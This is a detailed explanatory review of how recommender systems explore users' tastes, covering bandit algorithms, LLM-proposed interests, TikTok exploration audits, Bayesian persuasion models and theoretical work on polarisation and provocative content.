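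In the treatment group, the system reserved some slots for videos that were new or had received few positive reactions, choosing ones similar to what each user had watched before. Once a video passed a set number of positive reactions, it had to compete for slots normally. The number of videos that then got more than 100 further positive reactions within a week was 119 percent higher than in the control group, and the number that got more than 1,000 was 59 percent higher. Over three months, about 50 percent more videos passed each of the thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million.

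The evidence that this benefits users is less direct. In a separate four-week test, the researchers hid a random part of the platform's videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell more when more videos were hidden. A model trained on survey answers estimated who was satisfied. Su and colleagues infer that a larger stock of successful videos would raise satisfaction. That is plausible, but hiding videos that people already enjoy isn't the exact reverse of helping new ones succeed.

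They also built a form of Thompson sampling into the ranking model. The model turns each pairing of a user and a video into a vector φ, and the system draws a score from a normal distribution:

score drawn from N(φᵀβ, σ² φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

The first term is the ordinary prediction, with β as the learned weights. The second is the variance, in which Σ is a running total built from the vectors of past pairings and σ² sets the overall level of noise. The variance is high when a pairing is unlike past ones, so the video sometimes gets a high draw and moves up the ranking. The researchers used this method for one prediction, whether the user would finish the video.

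In practice, uncertainty was highest for videos that were recent or unpopular, and the user's level of activity made almost no difference. The variance formula doesn't include the reactions themselves, so a video gets no extra exploration merely because viewers disagree about it. This makes the method quite different from choosing films by entropy.

In a six-week test on 0.3 percent of traffic, positive reactions to recent videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 percent, depending on how recent the videos were. The number of different topics on which a user reacted positively rose by 1.25 percent. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, so exploration didn't worsen users' experience in this test.

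### Language models that propose new interests

Bandit algorithms can still have trouble finding interests unlike anything in a user's history. Google researchers have tried to address this with language models, which learn how topics relate to each other from their training text.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, divided short videos into 761 topic clusters. They trained Google's Gemini model on 7,610 cases in which users had moved from two familiar topics to a new one. In the paper's example, the user has recently watched videos about buses and tropical fruit, and the next topic is sea life. Running a large model every time somebody opened the app would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers ran it in advance on all 579,121 ordered pairs of topics and stored the answers in a table. An ordinary recommender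 then chose individual videos within the suggested topic. In live tests, this system showed a higher proportion of videos from topics new to the user than the existing recommenders did, and users liked its recommendations about as much as those from systems built to recommend more of what users already watch.

Some of the model's suggestions had no logical connection to the user's interests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, first tried to fix this by training the model directly to please users, but the model soon overused words that earned high scores, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys". They then used two models instead. One proposes five times as many new topics as the system needs, and the other selects those that similar users have reacted to best. This increased the share of videos with a positive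 viewing result and made recommendations slightly less novel, though still more novel than those of the other systems tested. The platform adopted the two-model system. Because the second model favours new topics that are likely to draw engagement, this kind of exploration isn't neutral.

A newer system drops the fixed list of topics. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write short descriptions of a user's existing interests and suggest three new but related interests for each. If a safety filter finds unsafe or sensitive topics in the output, the system goes back to the user's previous description. The paper doesn't list the topics it treats as sensitive. Such a filter could keep out some divisive subjects, but it checks only the name of an interest, not the videos the recommender then retrieves.

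The new system ran for over 30 days on a video platform with billions of users. Watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04 percent. These gains are small, but they add up on a platform of that size. Videos from the suggested new interests reached users' screens 41 percent less often than videos from existing interests, because the ranking models applied afterwards tended to place them lower. When they did appear, users were 13.6 percent more likely to watch them. The researchers take this as a sign that the language model finds real interests that ordinary systems miss. The higher watch rate could also be a selection effect, since the ranking models had already removed more of the weaker candidates from this group.

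### Exploration on TikTok and Douyin

TikTok has said that it explores, but not how much. It explained its main feed in a 2020 blog post. Cheik-Hussein (2020) reported in *TikTok reveals details, and challenges, of its recommendation algorithm* that the ranking starts from interests users express, and that the company described variety as an intentional part of the design that helps people find new categories. TikTok wrote in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) that the system also mixes different types of content with what people already love. In an undated introduction to the system, TikTok lists "new content exploration" among its design criteria.

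Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, published the principles of its algorithm on 30 March 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). The Chinese site Ganhuoku reports that Douyin predicts the probability of each user action and spaces out similar videos to keep feeds from becoming monotonous. Dou's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* (2025) reports that two months later, under pressure from a government campaign against "information bubbles", Douyin added a feature that deals with users' content preferences.

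A system can vary what it shows without exploring. If it already has clear evidence that a user likes both football and cooking, it will learn very little by alternating between them. None of these statements gives the share of videos that the system shows in order to learn, or describes how it picks those videos.

Outsiders have tried to estimate that share. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos in each of 220 users' viewing histories, which the users had requested from TikTok and donated to researchers. They classed a video as exploitation if TikTok had personalised it using the user's inferred interests or earlier actions, and as exploration if it hadn't.

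The researchers couldn't see why TikTok showed each video, so they looked for links between videos. They counted a video as exploitation if, for example, it had the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or shared a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end. Favourite videos and followed accounts also counted. They counted all other videos as exploration. By this method, slightly more than half of the videos were exploitation.

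Some videos will share a hashtag by chance. To measure how often, the researchers shuffled videos between users, which should remove any personalisation. The method still labelled about 20 percent of videos as exploitation. The researchers subtracted this from the 50 percent they had originally observed to get the lower end of their published estimate, that TikTok exploited known interests in 30 to 50 percent of videos. But subtracting the full 20 points corrects too much, because only videos that weren't personalised can be wrongly labelled as exploitation. If a fifth of those match by chance, an observed share of 50 percent implies a true share of about 38 percent.

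For comparison, the method labelled 31 percent of videos as exploitation for five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed at random. Among real users, the average ranged from 31 percent for the quarter with the least exploitation to 74 percent for the quarter with the most. Part of this difference comes from the method, because somebody who likes many videos creates more chances for a later video to match.

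The larger problem is that the method counts any video it cannot explain as "exploration". TikTok might show a video because similar users enjoyed it, without any shared hashtag or creator, and the method would wrongly label it exploration. The researchers accept that their figure may therefore be a lower bound on personalisation. TikTok might also show an unexplained video because it is popular everywhere, rather than as a test. The users were volunteers, and the analysis did not account for when each of them had joined, although TikTok may have changed its algorithm between those dates.

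In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) report a more recent measurement, using automated accounts they ran in January and February 2025. They gave some accounts set interests, defined by a list of hashtags about films, food, gaming, pets, comedy and relationships. These accounts either watched matching videos for longer or liked them. About 36 percent of the videos TikTok showed them had a matching hashtag. This is close to the earlier estimate, but the agreement isn't strong evidence because the list included tags as broad as "fun" and "love". Many videos would carry such tags even in a feed with no personalisation, and the researchers didn't subtract those matches.

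Over time, the share rose steadily for accounts that watched matching videos for longer. For accounts that liked matching videos, it fell until they had seen about 1,000 videos and then rose sharply, which could mean that TikTok explores first and exploits later. But when the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website, so TikTok's recommender may never have received the likes that supposedly caused this pattern.

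## Information design: choosing what users know

Bandit algorithms work as if users took whatever the system gave them. But users often decide whether to open an article, start a two-hour film or book a table, and the platform can only influence that decision through what it tells them. Information design means choosing what other people know in order to influence what they do. Economists have used it to study how platforms get people to try things, how platforms learn about tastes, and whether the resulting feeds would divide users. Nearly all of this work is theoretical, so whether its results apply to real feeds depends largely on how well its assumptions fit them.

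### Persuading a user who knows the rule

The basic model is Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) explains it as a game between someone who has information and someone who has to act. For example, a prosecutor might choose which evidence to seek so that a judge convicts as often as possible. A platform that wants people to try items has a similar problem.

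Suppose 30 percent of new items are good, and a user tries an item only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of being good. Only the platform knows which items are good. If the platform shares no information, the user tries none of them, because 30 percent is too low. If it reports the quality of every item honestly, the user tries the good 30 percent.

Now suppose the platform recommends every good item and 3/7 of the bad ones, and the user knows this. The recommended bad items make up 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 of all items, and the good items make up another 0.3, so the platform recommends 0.6 of all items. A recommended item is good with probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for the user to try it. The user tries 60 percent of all items, twice as many as under honest reporting, without believing anything false.

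The platform can't do better than this, because the user's estimate, averaged over every message the platform might send, has to equal the 30 percent they started with. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If more than 60 percent of items reached the 50 percent mark, the average would exceed 30 percent.

If a good item is worth 1 to the user and a bad one −1, honest reports are worth 0.3 per item on average. The biased recommendations are worth 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the user is no better off than with no platform.

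This result holds only if the platform commits to its rule and the user knows the rule and calculates correctly. Commitment is difficult because, once the user trusts the recommendations, the platform could increase trials to 100 percent by recommending everything. A user who suspected this would go back to trying nothing. Slivkins calls both assumptions standard but strong. They look doubtful for social media feeds, since companies revise their ranking formulas and few users could say how often their feed recommends something bad.

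### Getting users to try new items

The platform in that example profits at the user's expense, but the same technique can help users as a group. Anyone who tries an unfamiliar item risks disappointment, while what the platform learns mostly benefits later users, so each person would rather leave the experimenting to others. Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry (2014) and, separately, Yeon-Koo Che and Johannes Hörner (2018) introduced the problem of how a platform can get users to experiment anyway, now known as incentivised exploration.

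This invented example is based on a case that Slivkins solves. Podcast A is worth either 0.2 or 0.8 to everybody, with equal probability, so people expect 0.5. They expect only 0.4 from podcast B, which is new. The first user therefore tries A. If the platform publishes the result, the second user tries B only if A is worth 0.2, which happens half the time. If A is worth 0.8, nobody ever tries B, even if B is worth 0.9.

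Suppose the platform keeps the result to itself. It recommends B whenever A was bad, and half the time when A was good. It then recommends B with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A user who gets this recommendation can't tell whether A was good or bad, so their estimate of A becomes (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) / 0.75 = 0.4. This equals what they expect from B, so they have no reason to refuse. (If users prefer the familiar podcast when the two look equal, the platform has to recommend B slightly less often.) Once somebody has tried B, the platform can direct everyone else to the better podcast.

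With many users and noisy reactions, the platform can use what Slivkins calls "hidden persuasion". It starts by collecting reactions to A. After that, most recommendations are its honest best guess, but with a small probability ε it lets a bandit algorithm choose. Users accept a recommendation of B because it is probably honest. The following limit on ε is low enough to guarantee this:

ε < 1/3 × (probability that the evidence favours B) × (B's average advantage when it does)

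In the podcast example, the limit is 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1/30, so the platform learns at least about 1/30 as fast as the bandit algorithm running at full speed. The limit is cautious, and more efficient methods exist. But if no evidence about A could make B look better, no recommendation policy will persuade anyone to try B.

How much the platform can ask of users may also change over time. Peking University HSBC Business School's *Information design for social learning on a recommendation platform* (2026) summarises a model by Chen Lyu in which the best standard for recommending a product falls and then rises over the product's life. The platform has to be strict at first because users know it has learned little and are sceptical. It can relax the standard as they come to expect better-informed advice. After bad early feedback, it may be best to stop recommending a young product for a while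 and then try again.

Even well-informed users may not cooperate. Slivkins notes that people may dislike being singled out for experiments, or distrust recommendations that come without reasons. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes a system that shows people past reviews instead of telling them what to choose. The platform decides in advance which earlier users' reviews each person will see, so it can't select the flattering ones. It puts some early users into separate "focus groups" whose members see only each other's reviews. By chance, the familiar option disappoints some groups, which then try the alternative. Later users see the reviews from many groups together. The system only requires people to take the reviews at face value. Its most elaborate version still learns at the best possible rate.

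Incentivised exploration fits restaurants, films and news headlines better than short videos. TikTok doesn't need to convince users that the next video is probably good, because the video starts automatically and they find out within seconds. Su and colleagues' system likewise just reserved slots for new videos. Users of such a feed mainly decide whether to keep scrolling, which still limits how many bad videos a platform can test on them.

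### Learning a user's private type

In the models above, the platform knows what users want but is uncertain about the items. The opposite problem is learning a user's private type, meaning tastes or standards that only the user knows.

Suppose the platform in the first example doesn't know that the user requires a 50 percent chance of quality. If the user required 60 percent, the platform could recommend only 2/7 of the bad items, because 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If they required 40 percent, it could recommend 9/14 of them. The platform can learn the user's unstated requirement by adding bad items until the user stops following its recommendations. It has reason to add them slowly, because recommending slightly too few loses a few trials, while recommending slightly too many loses all of them.

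Users can also choose what to disclose. *Strategic information disclosure with communication constraints and private preferences* (Vasconcelos and Câmara, 2024) models a user who cares about two topics and puts a private weight between 0 and 1 on the first. The platform has one piece of news about each topic but can send only one of them. It wants to send the more surprising one, after adjusting for how much the user cares about each topic. The user can describe their weight only with a few possible messages, such as "like" and "dislike".

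In equilibrium, each message covers a range of tastes, and the platform chooses items for the average user who sends it. In the paper's numerical example, users whose weight on the first topic is below about 0.62 send one message, and the rest send the other. The platform treats everyone in the lower group as having a weight of 0.31 and everyone in the upper group as having a weight of 0.81. When both items are equally surprising, a user with a weight of 0.60 would prefer news on the first topic, but the platform sends news on the second because it assumes the user puts a weight of 0.31 on the first topic and 0.69 on the second.

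In this model, the user and the platform have the same goal, so neither has a reason to hide anything, and the errors come entirely from the small number of possible messages. Vasconcelos and Câmara leave the case of users who want to conceal their political interests to future work. The limit on messages also looks too tight for real feeds, where platforms observe viewing time and much else besides button presses.

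In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) asks how much minority content an algorithm will show when it measures users' preferences with error. Users belong to either a majority or a minority, and each group prefers its own content. The algorithm is designed to serve users, and it uses a noisy signal of each user's group to show them the content more likely to suit them.

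Depending on the noise in the signal, the share of users who see minority content can be anything from zero to twice the minority's share of users. If the signal is useless, the algorithm shows everybody majority content. At the other extreme, suppose 30 percent of users belong to the minority, and all of them send the same signal as 3/7 of the majority. Half of the users who send that signal belong to the minority, so showing all of them minority content is as good as any other choice, and minority content can reach 60 percent of users. The arithmetic is the same as in the persuasion example, and Haupt shows that the two models are mathematically equivalent.

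Minority content can exceed the minority's share of users even if the noise is symmetric, meaning that it affects both groups in the same way, though Haupt argues that it can't. Suppose 30 percent of users belong to the minority and a measurement identifies each user's group correctly 80 percent of the time. It correctly labels 24 percent of all users as minority (0.3 × 0.8) and mislabels another 14 percent as minority (0.7 × 0.2). Most people with the label belong to the minority, so the algorithm shows all of them minority content, which reaches 38 percent of users.

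The claim does hold for bell-shaped noise, which is Haupt's main example. The table shows the results of Haupt's decision rule when the minority is 30 percent and the two groups' average signals are one unit apart.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Users shown minority content | Minority users shown their own content | Majority users shown their own content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
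| 0.5 | 27 percent | 72 percent | 92 percent |
| 1 | 17 percent | 36 percent | 91 percent |

Most of the harm from this noise falls on the minority, but the noise also keeps the two groups' feeds from separating completely, which would happen if the platform measured everyone's type perfectly. In this model, as a platform gets better at inferring tastes, it serves people better but also separates the groups' feeds more. The model treats the noise as fixed, although a real platform can reduce it by exploring. It also assumes two types of user, while real tastes don't divide so neatly.

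### Users who are learning their own tastes

Users may not know their own tastes either. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) study a consumer who learns her preferences from experiences that a provider chooses. They call this "data design" because the provider influences the data she learns from instead of sending her messages.

Each experience is a bundle, which can be several goods together or one product with several features. The consumer's enjoyment is the sum of what each feature is worth to her, plus random noise. She estimates these values by regression, the standard statistical method for separating the effects of several causes. When an experience is better or worse than expected, she updates all her estimates at once:

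new estimates = old estimates + surprise × W x / (1 + xᵀW x)

Here x lists how much of each feature the new bundle contains, and W measures how uncertain her estimates are and how they depend on each other. W is the inverse of a matrix that records how often each feature and each pair of features has appeared.

Suppose a user has watched one comedy video, one political video and one piece of political comedy. She then watches another comedy video and enjoys it 1 point more than expected. Her estimate for comedy rises by 0.4, and her estimate for politics falls by 0.2, although the new video had nothing to do with politics. If she likes comedy more than she thought, the jokes were probably why she enjoyed the political comedy.

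What she watches next determines how quickly she learns. The table gives her uncertainty as the total variance of her two estimates, in multiples of the noise variance. The three options are the same size to make the comparison fair.

| Next video | Uncertainty afterwards (1.33 before) |
|---|---|
| Equal mix of comedy and politics | 1.25 |
| Comedy alone | 1.00 |
| More comedy than usual, less politics | 0.83 |

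The equal mix is the popularity-based choice, since it repeats the combination that dominates her history, and she learns the least from it. Even after 1,000 more such videos, her uncertainty would stay above 1, because she would know how much she likes the combination but not which half of it she likes. She learns the most in a single step from the last option, which breaks the correlation between the two features. Della Lena and colleagues prove that these choices lead to the slowest and fastest learning when the provider doesn't know her tastes. In the long run, she learns fastest by experiencing each feature separately and equally often.

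A provider that knows a user's tastes can stop her from learning anything about them. If she overrates politics by 0.2 and underrates comedy by 0.2, an equal mix of the two is on average as good as she expects, so she has no reason to correct either mistake. According to Della Lena and colleagues, a monopolist that doesn't know its customers' tastes should offer the popular bundle if it expects them to be disappointed, and the correlation-breaking bundle if it expects them to be pleasantly surprised.

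The same algebra applies to a platform that estimates a user's tastes by regression. If it shows her only political comedy, it can't tell whether she likes the jokes or the politics either. A platform that wants to learn about its users therefore has a reason to vary the combinations of topic and style it shows, which would also help users understand their own tastes.

The weakest assumption is that tastes are fixed and only need discovering. Months of political videos might create an interest in politics. The consumer in the model also remembers every experience and weighs them all correctly, which real people can't do. Finally, the best bundle may include a negative amount of a topic such as politics, which a feed can't contain. A platform could only approximate that bundle, for example by favouring items that rarely appear alongside the usual ones.

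### News that contradicts the reader

Some models of this kind apply directly to political division. In *Breaking echo chambers with personalized news*, Wu (2022) models a news service that wants clicks, such as Google News, and finds that it should recommend articles that disagree with a user's bias.

Wu's main example has two parties and equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning news sources. A source always praises its own side's party when that party is more competent. When the other party is more competent, the source praises that party only a quarter of the time. A user wants to vote for the more competent party, and believes with probability 0.8 that it is the left one. She sees a headline that praises one party, but has to click to find out which kind of source it comes from.

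A headline that praises the left party is useless to her because she will vote left whatever the article says, as she would have anyway. She will be right with probability 0.8.

A headline that praises the right party might change her vote. If the article comes from a left-leaning source, it proves that the right party is better, because such a source never praises that party otherwise. The right party is better with probability 0.2, and in that case a fifth of the articles praising it come from left-leaning sources, so the probability of finding such an article is 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.04. (Wu's text gives 0.06, but the set-up implies 0.04.) Clicking therefore raises her chance of voting correctly from 0.80 to 0.84. She will click if the effort of reading matters less to her than this gain of 0.04, so the platform shows her the headline she disagrees with.

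Contradictory news doesn't necessarily make her more moderate. In the other 96 percent of cases, the article comes from a right-leaning source, and her belief in the left party rises slightly, to a probability of 0.8 / 0.96 = 0.83. She sees more mixed news, but her opinion usually moves a little further towards the party she already favoured.

The result reverses if she has to subscribe to a source instead of choosing a headline. A left-leaning source gives her a 0.85 chance of voting correctly, compared with 0.80 for a right-leaning one, because it would occasionally report that her own side is worse. Wu therefore doesn't claim that the result for headlines applies to social media, where people follow accounts much as they subscribe to newspapers. As supporting evidence, Wu cites a 2016 study by Seth Flaxman and colleagues in which opposing views made up about 18 percent of the political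 news that people reached through an aggregator, compared with 2.5 percent for direct visits to news sites. However, people who use aggregators may differ from people who don't.

The most doubtful assumption for a feed is that people read political news in order to vote correctly. In *Feed for Good?*, Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024) assume that social media users enjoy reading posts, expressing their own views and agreeing with others. How likely a user is to keep scrolling after each post depends on how much they enjoyed it. The platform knows how similar users are to each other and maximises the number of posts they read. It shows people too many posts by users like themselves, even though they also value learning and would prefer more variety. As the platform grows, each feed fills with near-copies of the user's own views and people stop learning anything from it.

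These two results seem to conflict because the models describe different readers. Disagreement attracts people who click because an article might change a decision, but puts off people who keep scrolling because agreement is pleasant. Neither paper covers readers who enjoy being angry at the other side. They would also click on opposing posts, but for reasons that have little to do with learning.

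### Segregated feeds and polarised behaviour

Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, ask what happens to behaviour when a platform decides who sees whose posts. Their users are either left-leaning or right-leaning, and each writes one post that probably, but not certainly, matches their own leaning. Each user then takes an action, such as how actively to take part in a campaign, and tries to minimise a loss:

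loss = (1 − α) × (action − ideal action)² + α × (average squared distance from other users' actions)

ideal action = β₁ × public mood + β₂ × own leaning

The public mood is the sum of everyone's posts, most of which a user may never see. α measures a user's desire to conform, β₁ measures how much the public mood matters to them, and β₂ measures how much their own leaning matters. A post is informative both as part of the public mood and as a clue to how its author will act.

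Behaviour can be more polarised when each side sees only the other's posts than when each sees only its own. Chitiva and Hernández give an example with three users on each side, a strong desire to conform (α = 0.9), and users who care far more about the public mood (β₁ = 5) than about their own leaning (β₂ = 0.3). Polarisation, measured as the variance of the users' actions, is 0.4287 when each side sees only its own posts and 0.5108 when each side sees only the other's.

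| Average squared difference between two users' actions | Each side sees its own posts | Each side sees the other's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Same side | 0.000001 | 0.4982 |
| Opposite sides | 1.7148 | 1.7112 |

The gap between the two sides is almost the same in both cases, though slightly larger with segregated feeds. The whole difference in variance comes from disagreement within each side. When allies see all of each other's posts, they have the same information and act almost identically. When users see only their opponents' posts, each also knows their own post, which their allies can't see, so allies act differently from one another.

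This makes the result less surprising than it sounds. Most people who worry about polarisation mean two camps moving apart, but variance also counts differences of opinion inside a camp. In this example, the distance between the two sides is still slightly greater with segregated feeds. They also produce the highest variance when users care mainly about their own leaning. Chitiva and Hernández are right to distinguish segregated exposure from polarised behaviour, but the example doesn't show that echo chambers bring opposing sides together.

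In a second example, showing each side only the other's posts produces less polarisation than showing everyone all posts. Users in this example care mostly about their own leaning (β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 1) and have a moderate desire to conform. The variance falls from 0.0608 to 0.0455, and the distance between the two sides' average actions falls from 0.4927 to 0.4148. Each user treats the posts in their feed as a fair sample of the population and moves towards them.

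This second result holds only if users don't realise that the platform chose the posts according to their politics. A user who noticed that every post came from the other side would stop treating the posts as typical. Chitiva and Hernández acknowledge that their solution would not apply if users knew how the platform selects posts. They defend the assumption by arguing that people can't observe the algorithm. That is reasonable for subtle changes to a feed, but not for a feed that contains only opposing views.

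Other assumptions also fit real feeds poorly. In the model, users don't choose what to post, so nobody exaggerates to gain influence or attention. Each example has only six users, and with thousands, the one post that separates a user from their allies would probably matter very little compared with everything they have both read. The model measures what people do, not how they feel about their opponents. Chitiva and Hernández cite a field experiment in which X's algorithm made users' political opinions more conservative. But *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) notes that the experiment found no change in affective polarisation.

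## Do platforms show provocative content in order to learn tastes?

The claim that platforms use provocative posts to discover people's tastes assumes both that reactions to such posts are especially informative and that platforms choose the posts for that reason. The reactions could be especially informative even if platforms don't choose the posts to learn from them.

### How much a divisive post reveals

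To illustrate the first part, suppose a new user is equally likely to be one of two types, left or right. Both types like a recipe with probability 0.6. Left users like a post mocking a right-wing politician with probability 0.9, and right users like it with probability 0.1. For a post mocking a left-wing politician, these two probabilities are swapped.

The information in a reaction is the average amount by which it reduces the platform's uncertainty about the user's type. In bits:

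information = H(overall probability of a like) − average over the types of H(that type's probability of a like)

Here H(p) is the entropy of a reaction that is a like with probability p.

For either partisan post, the overall probability is 0.5, so the first term is 1. H(0.9) and H(0.1) are both 0.47, so one reaction provides about 0.53 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the type with certainty. For the recipe, both terms equal H(0.6), so the reaction provides no information about the type.

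Suppose the platform first shows the post mocking the right-wing politician. A like raises the probability that the user is on the left from 0.5 to 0.9, and no like lowers it to 0.1. Either way, the platform can then show posts that suit the more likely type, each with a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of a like. The first post has a 0.5 chance of a like, compared with 0.6 for the recipe, so showing it loses 0.1 expected likes. Each later post gains 0.22 over the recipe, so a single later view more than makes up for the loss.

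One test also segregates what the two types of user see. Afterwards, 90 percent of left users get left-wing posts and 90 percent of right users get right-wing ones, although nobody's tastes or opinions have changed.

A system that ranks each post only by its chance of a like would never run this test, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. To run it, a system must also give some weight to later views or to information itself.

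The example makes learning easier for the platform than it really is, because it assumes that every view produces an answer. Real users react to only a tiny share of the posts they see. If all the probabilities in the example were 100 times smaller, a like would be just as informative, but the platform would learn almost nothing when a user didn't react. The average information per view would fall to 0.0027 bits, and the platform would need about 91 further views to make up for what it lost by running the test. That isn't many for somebody who watches short videos every day, and viewing time gives the platform some evidence even when the user doesn't press a button.

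Provocation alone doesn't make a post informative about users' politics. If a video of a man kicking a dog leads 80 percent of users on both the left and the right to leave an angry comment, a platform can't use the comments to tell the two groups apart, though it might learn who comments readily. A formula that rewards comments would still rank the video highly, even though showing it wouldn't help a system work out people's politics.

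Harmless items can also distinguish the two types of user. Suppose one type likes videos about pickup trucks with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6, the same as for the recipe, so the platform loses no likes on average by showing trucks instead. One reaction yields only 0.12 bits of information about the user's type, but six yield 0.52 bits if the reactions are independent within each type. A platform that can wait for six views therefore learns about as much from trucks as from one post attacking a politician. The partisan post works faster, which matters most with new users.

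No published model seems to contain the whole argument that platforms pick provocative posts because the reactions reveal a user's type. The closest methods are those for questioning new users. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) builds on a technique that presents one item at a time, sorts people into "lovers", "haters" and "unknowns" (who don't rate it), and uses each answer to choose the next item. *Eliciting New Wikipedia Users' Interests via Automatically Mined Questionnaires* (2019) lists "contention", or how much users disagree about an item, among the usual criteria for choosing such questions. Either approach could favour a partisan post over a recipe. But users know that they are answering questions, and neither approach requires the items to be provocative.

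Other models share part of this logic, but their platforms don't choose content in order to learn tastes. In *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), likes gradually reveal users' types to the platform, which is only trying to maximise likes. Della Lena and colleagues analyse which experiences are most informative, but to the consumer rather than the platform. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), extreme posts rise because people with extreme views engage more, whether or not the platform learns anything from it.

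The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes a different claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will make users more predictable by changing their preferences, and that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict. The user in the example also becomes easier to predict, but only because the platform knows more about them. Evidence that feeds are getting more partisan would fit both accounts, so telling them apart requires measuring whether the user's tastes changed.

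### Posts that draw more reactions

*Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that aims only to show people what is good for them, whereas the platform in the example aims for likes. The paper examines whether such a platform could still favour provocative content simply because it draws more reactions.

In one model, a bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses an item to show one user. Each item has a value to the user and a separate feedback rate, which is the probability that the user reacts to it. An excellent educational video may draw no response, while people may reply to a controversial post because they agree with it or are furious. When the user doesn't react, the algorithm learns nothing about the item's value.

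Dai and colleagues track two quantities for each item. The pull count is the expected number of times the algorithm shows it. The feedback count is the expected number of times the algorithm observes a reaction to it:

feedback count = feedback rate × pull count

They then raise one item's feedback rate, keep everything else the same, and work out how both counts change. They consider only "no-regret" algorithms, whose average regret per showing shrinks towards zero over time. All of these are good by the usual standard, but they treat reactive items in opposite ways.

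The proof starts with any no-regret algorithm designed for items that always draw a reaction. Dai and colleagues adapt it to unreliable reactions in three ways:

- Repeat until a reaction. The new algorithm keeps showing the chosen item until the user reacts, then passes that reaction to the original algorithm. A higher feedback rate means fewer showings for each reaction, so the pull count falls or stays the same.
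- Equal blocks. The new algorithm shows every chosen item the same number of times, enough to make at least one reaction very likely, and passes on one reaction picked at random. The pull count barely depends on the feedback rate.
- Longer blocks for reactive items. The length of each block is proportional to 1 plus the item's feedback rate, so more reactive items get more showings.

The table applies their formulas to a calm item with a feedback rate of 0.1 and a provocative item with a rate of 0.5, assuming a million showings in total. It gives the average result each time the original algorithm chooses an item.

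| Method | Showings of the calm item | Showings of the provocative item | Reactions to the calm item | Reactions to the provocative item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat until a reaction | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal blocks | 415 | 415 | 42 | 208 |
| Longer blocks for reactive items | 456 | 622 | 46 | 311 |

The items are best thought of as kinds of content, since nobody would show a person the same post 415 times in a row. The three methods also differ in plausibility. The one that favours provocative items requires every feedback rate to be known in advance, and it discards all but one of the reactions in each block, so its extra showings add no information. Dai and colleagues designed it to prove that such behaviour is compatible with low regret. The proof succeeds, but it gives no reason to expect engineers to build such a method.

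Repeating an item until the user reacts is less wasteful, because the algorithm never shows an item more often than it needs to. Its regret is at most the original algorithm's regret divided by the lowest feedback rate, so if that rate is 0.1, its regret is at most ten times as high. Contrary to the popular claim, this method can stop showing provocative items sooner, because they draw reactions quickly.

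In simulations, too, items with higher feedback rates tended to be shown less. Dai and colleagues ran three algorithms on 100 random cases, each with 100 items and 1,000 showings. Two were versions of a method that repeats an item until the user reacts, and the third adapted a standard algorithm called EXP3. The average correlation between an item's feedback rate and the number of times it was shown ranged from −0.33 to −0.23. The third algorithm was less consistent than the others. In two tests with two items each, which differed only in which item was better for the user, a higher feedback rate led to more showings in one test and fewer in the other.

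The average correlation between feedback counts and the feedback rate was between 0.43 and 0.74, so provocative items drew more reactions in total even though the algorithms showed them somewhat less. This is unavoidable for the best item, because a no-regret algorithm ends up showing it nearly all the time, and doubling its feedback rate therefore roughly doubles its reactions. Dai and colleagues point out that creators who want reactions might respond by making more incendiary posts, though the model doesn't include creators.

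The model is a limited account of probing in two ways. In the model, a reaction to an item reveals only that item's value, whereas the partisan post in the earlier example was useful because a user's reaction to it predicted their reactions to other posts. The model also treats silence as missing data. A system that counts silence as a sign of low interest would underrate the excellent educational video, which would help provocative posts for a reason unrelated to their information value.

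### Posts that get mixed reactions

Some learning algorithms favour safe options, a bias that could work against divisive content. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the option that has done best so far and sometimes picks at random. In their version, the random picks become rarer over time. The algorithm chooses between a safe option that always yields 0 and a risky one that yields 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, so a risk-neutral algorithm should choose each about half the time. They prove that epsilon-greedy instead chooses the safe option with a probability that approaches 1.

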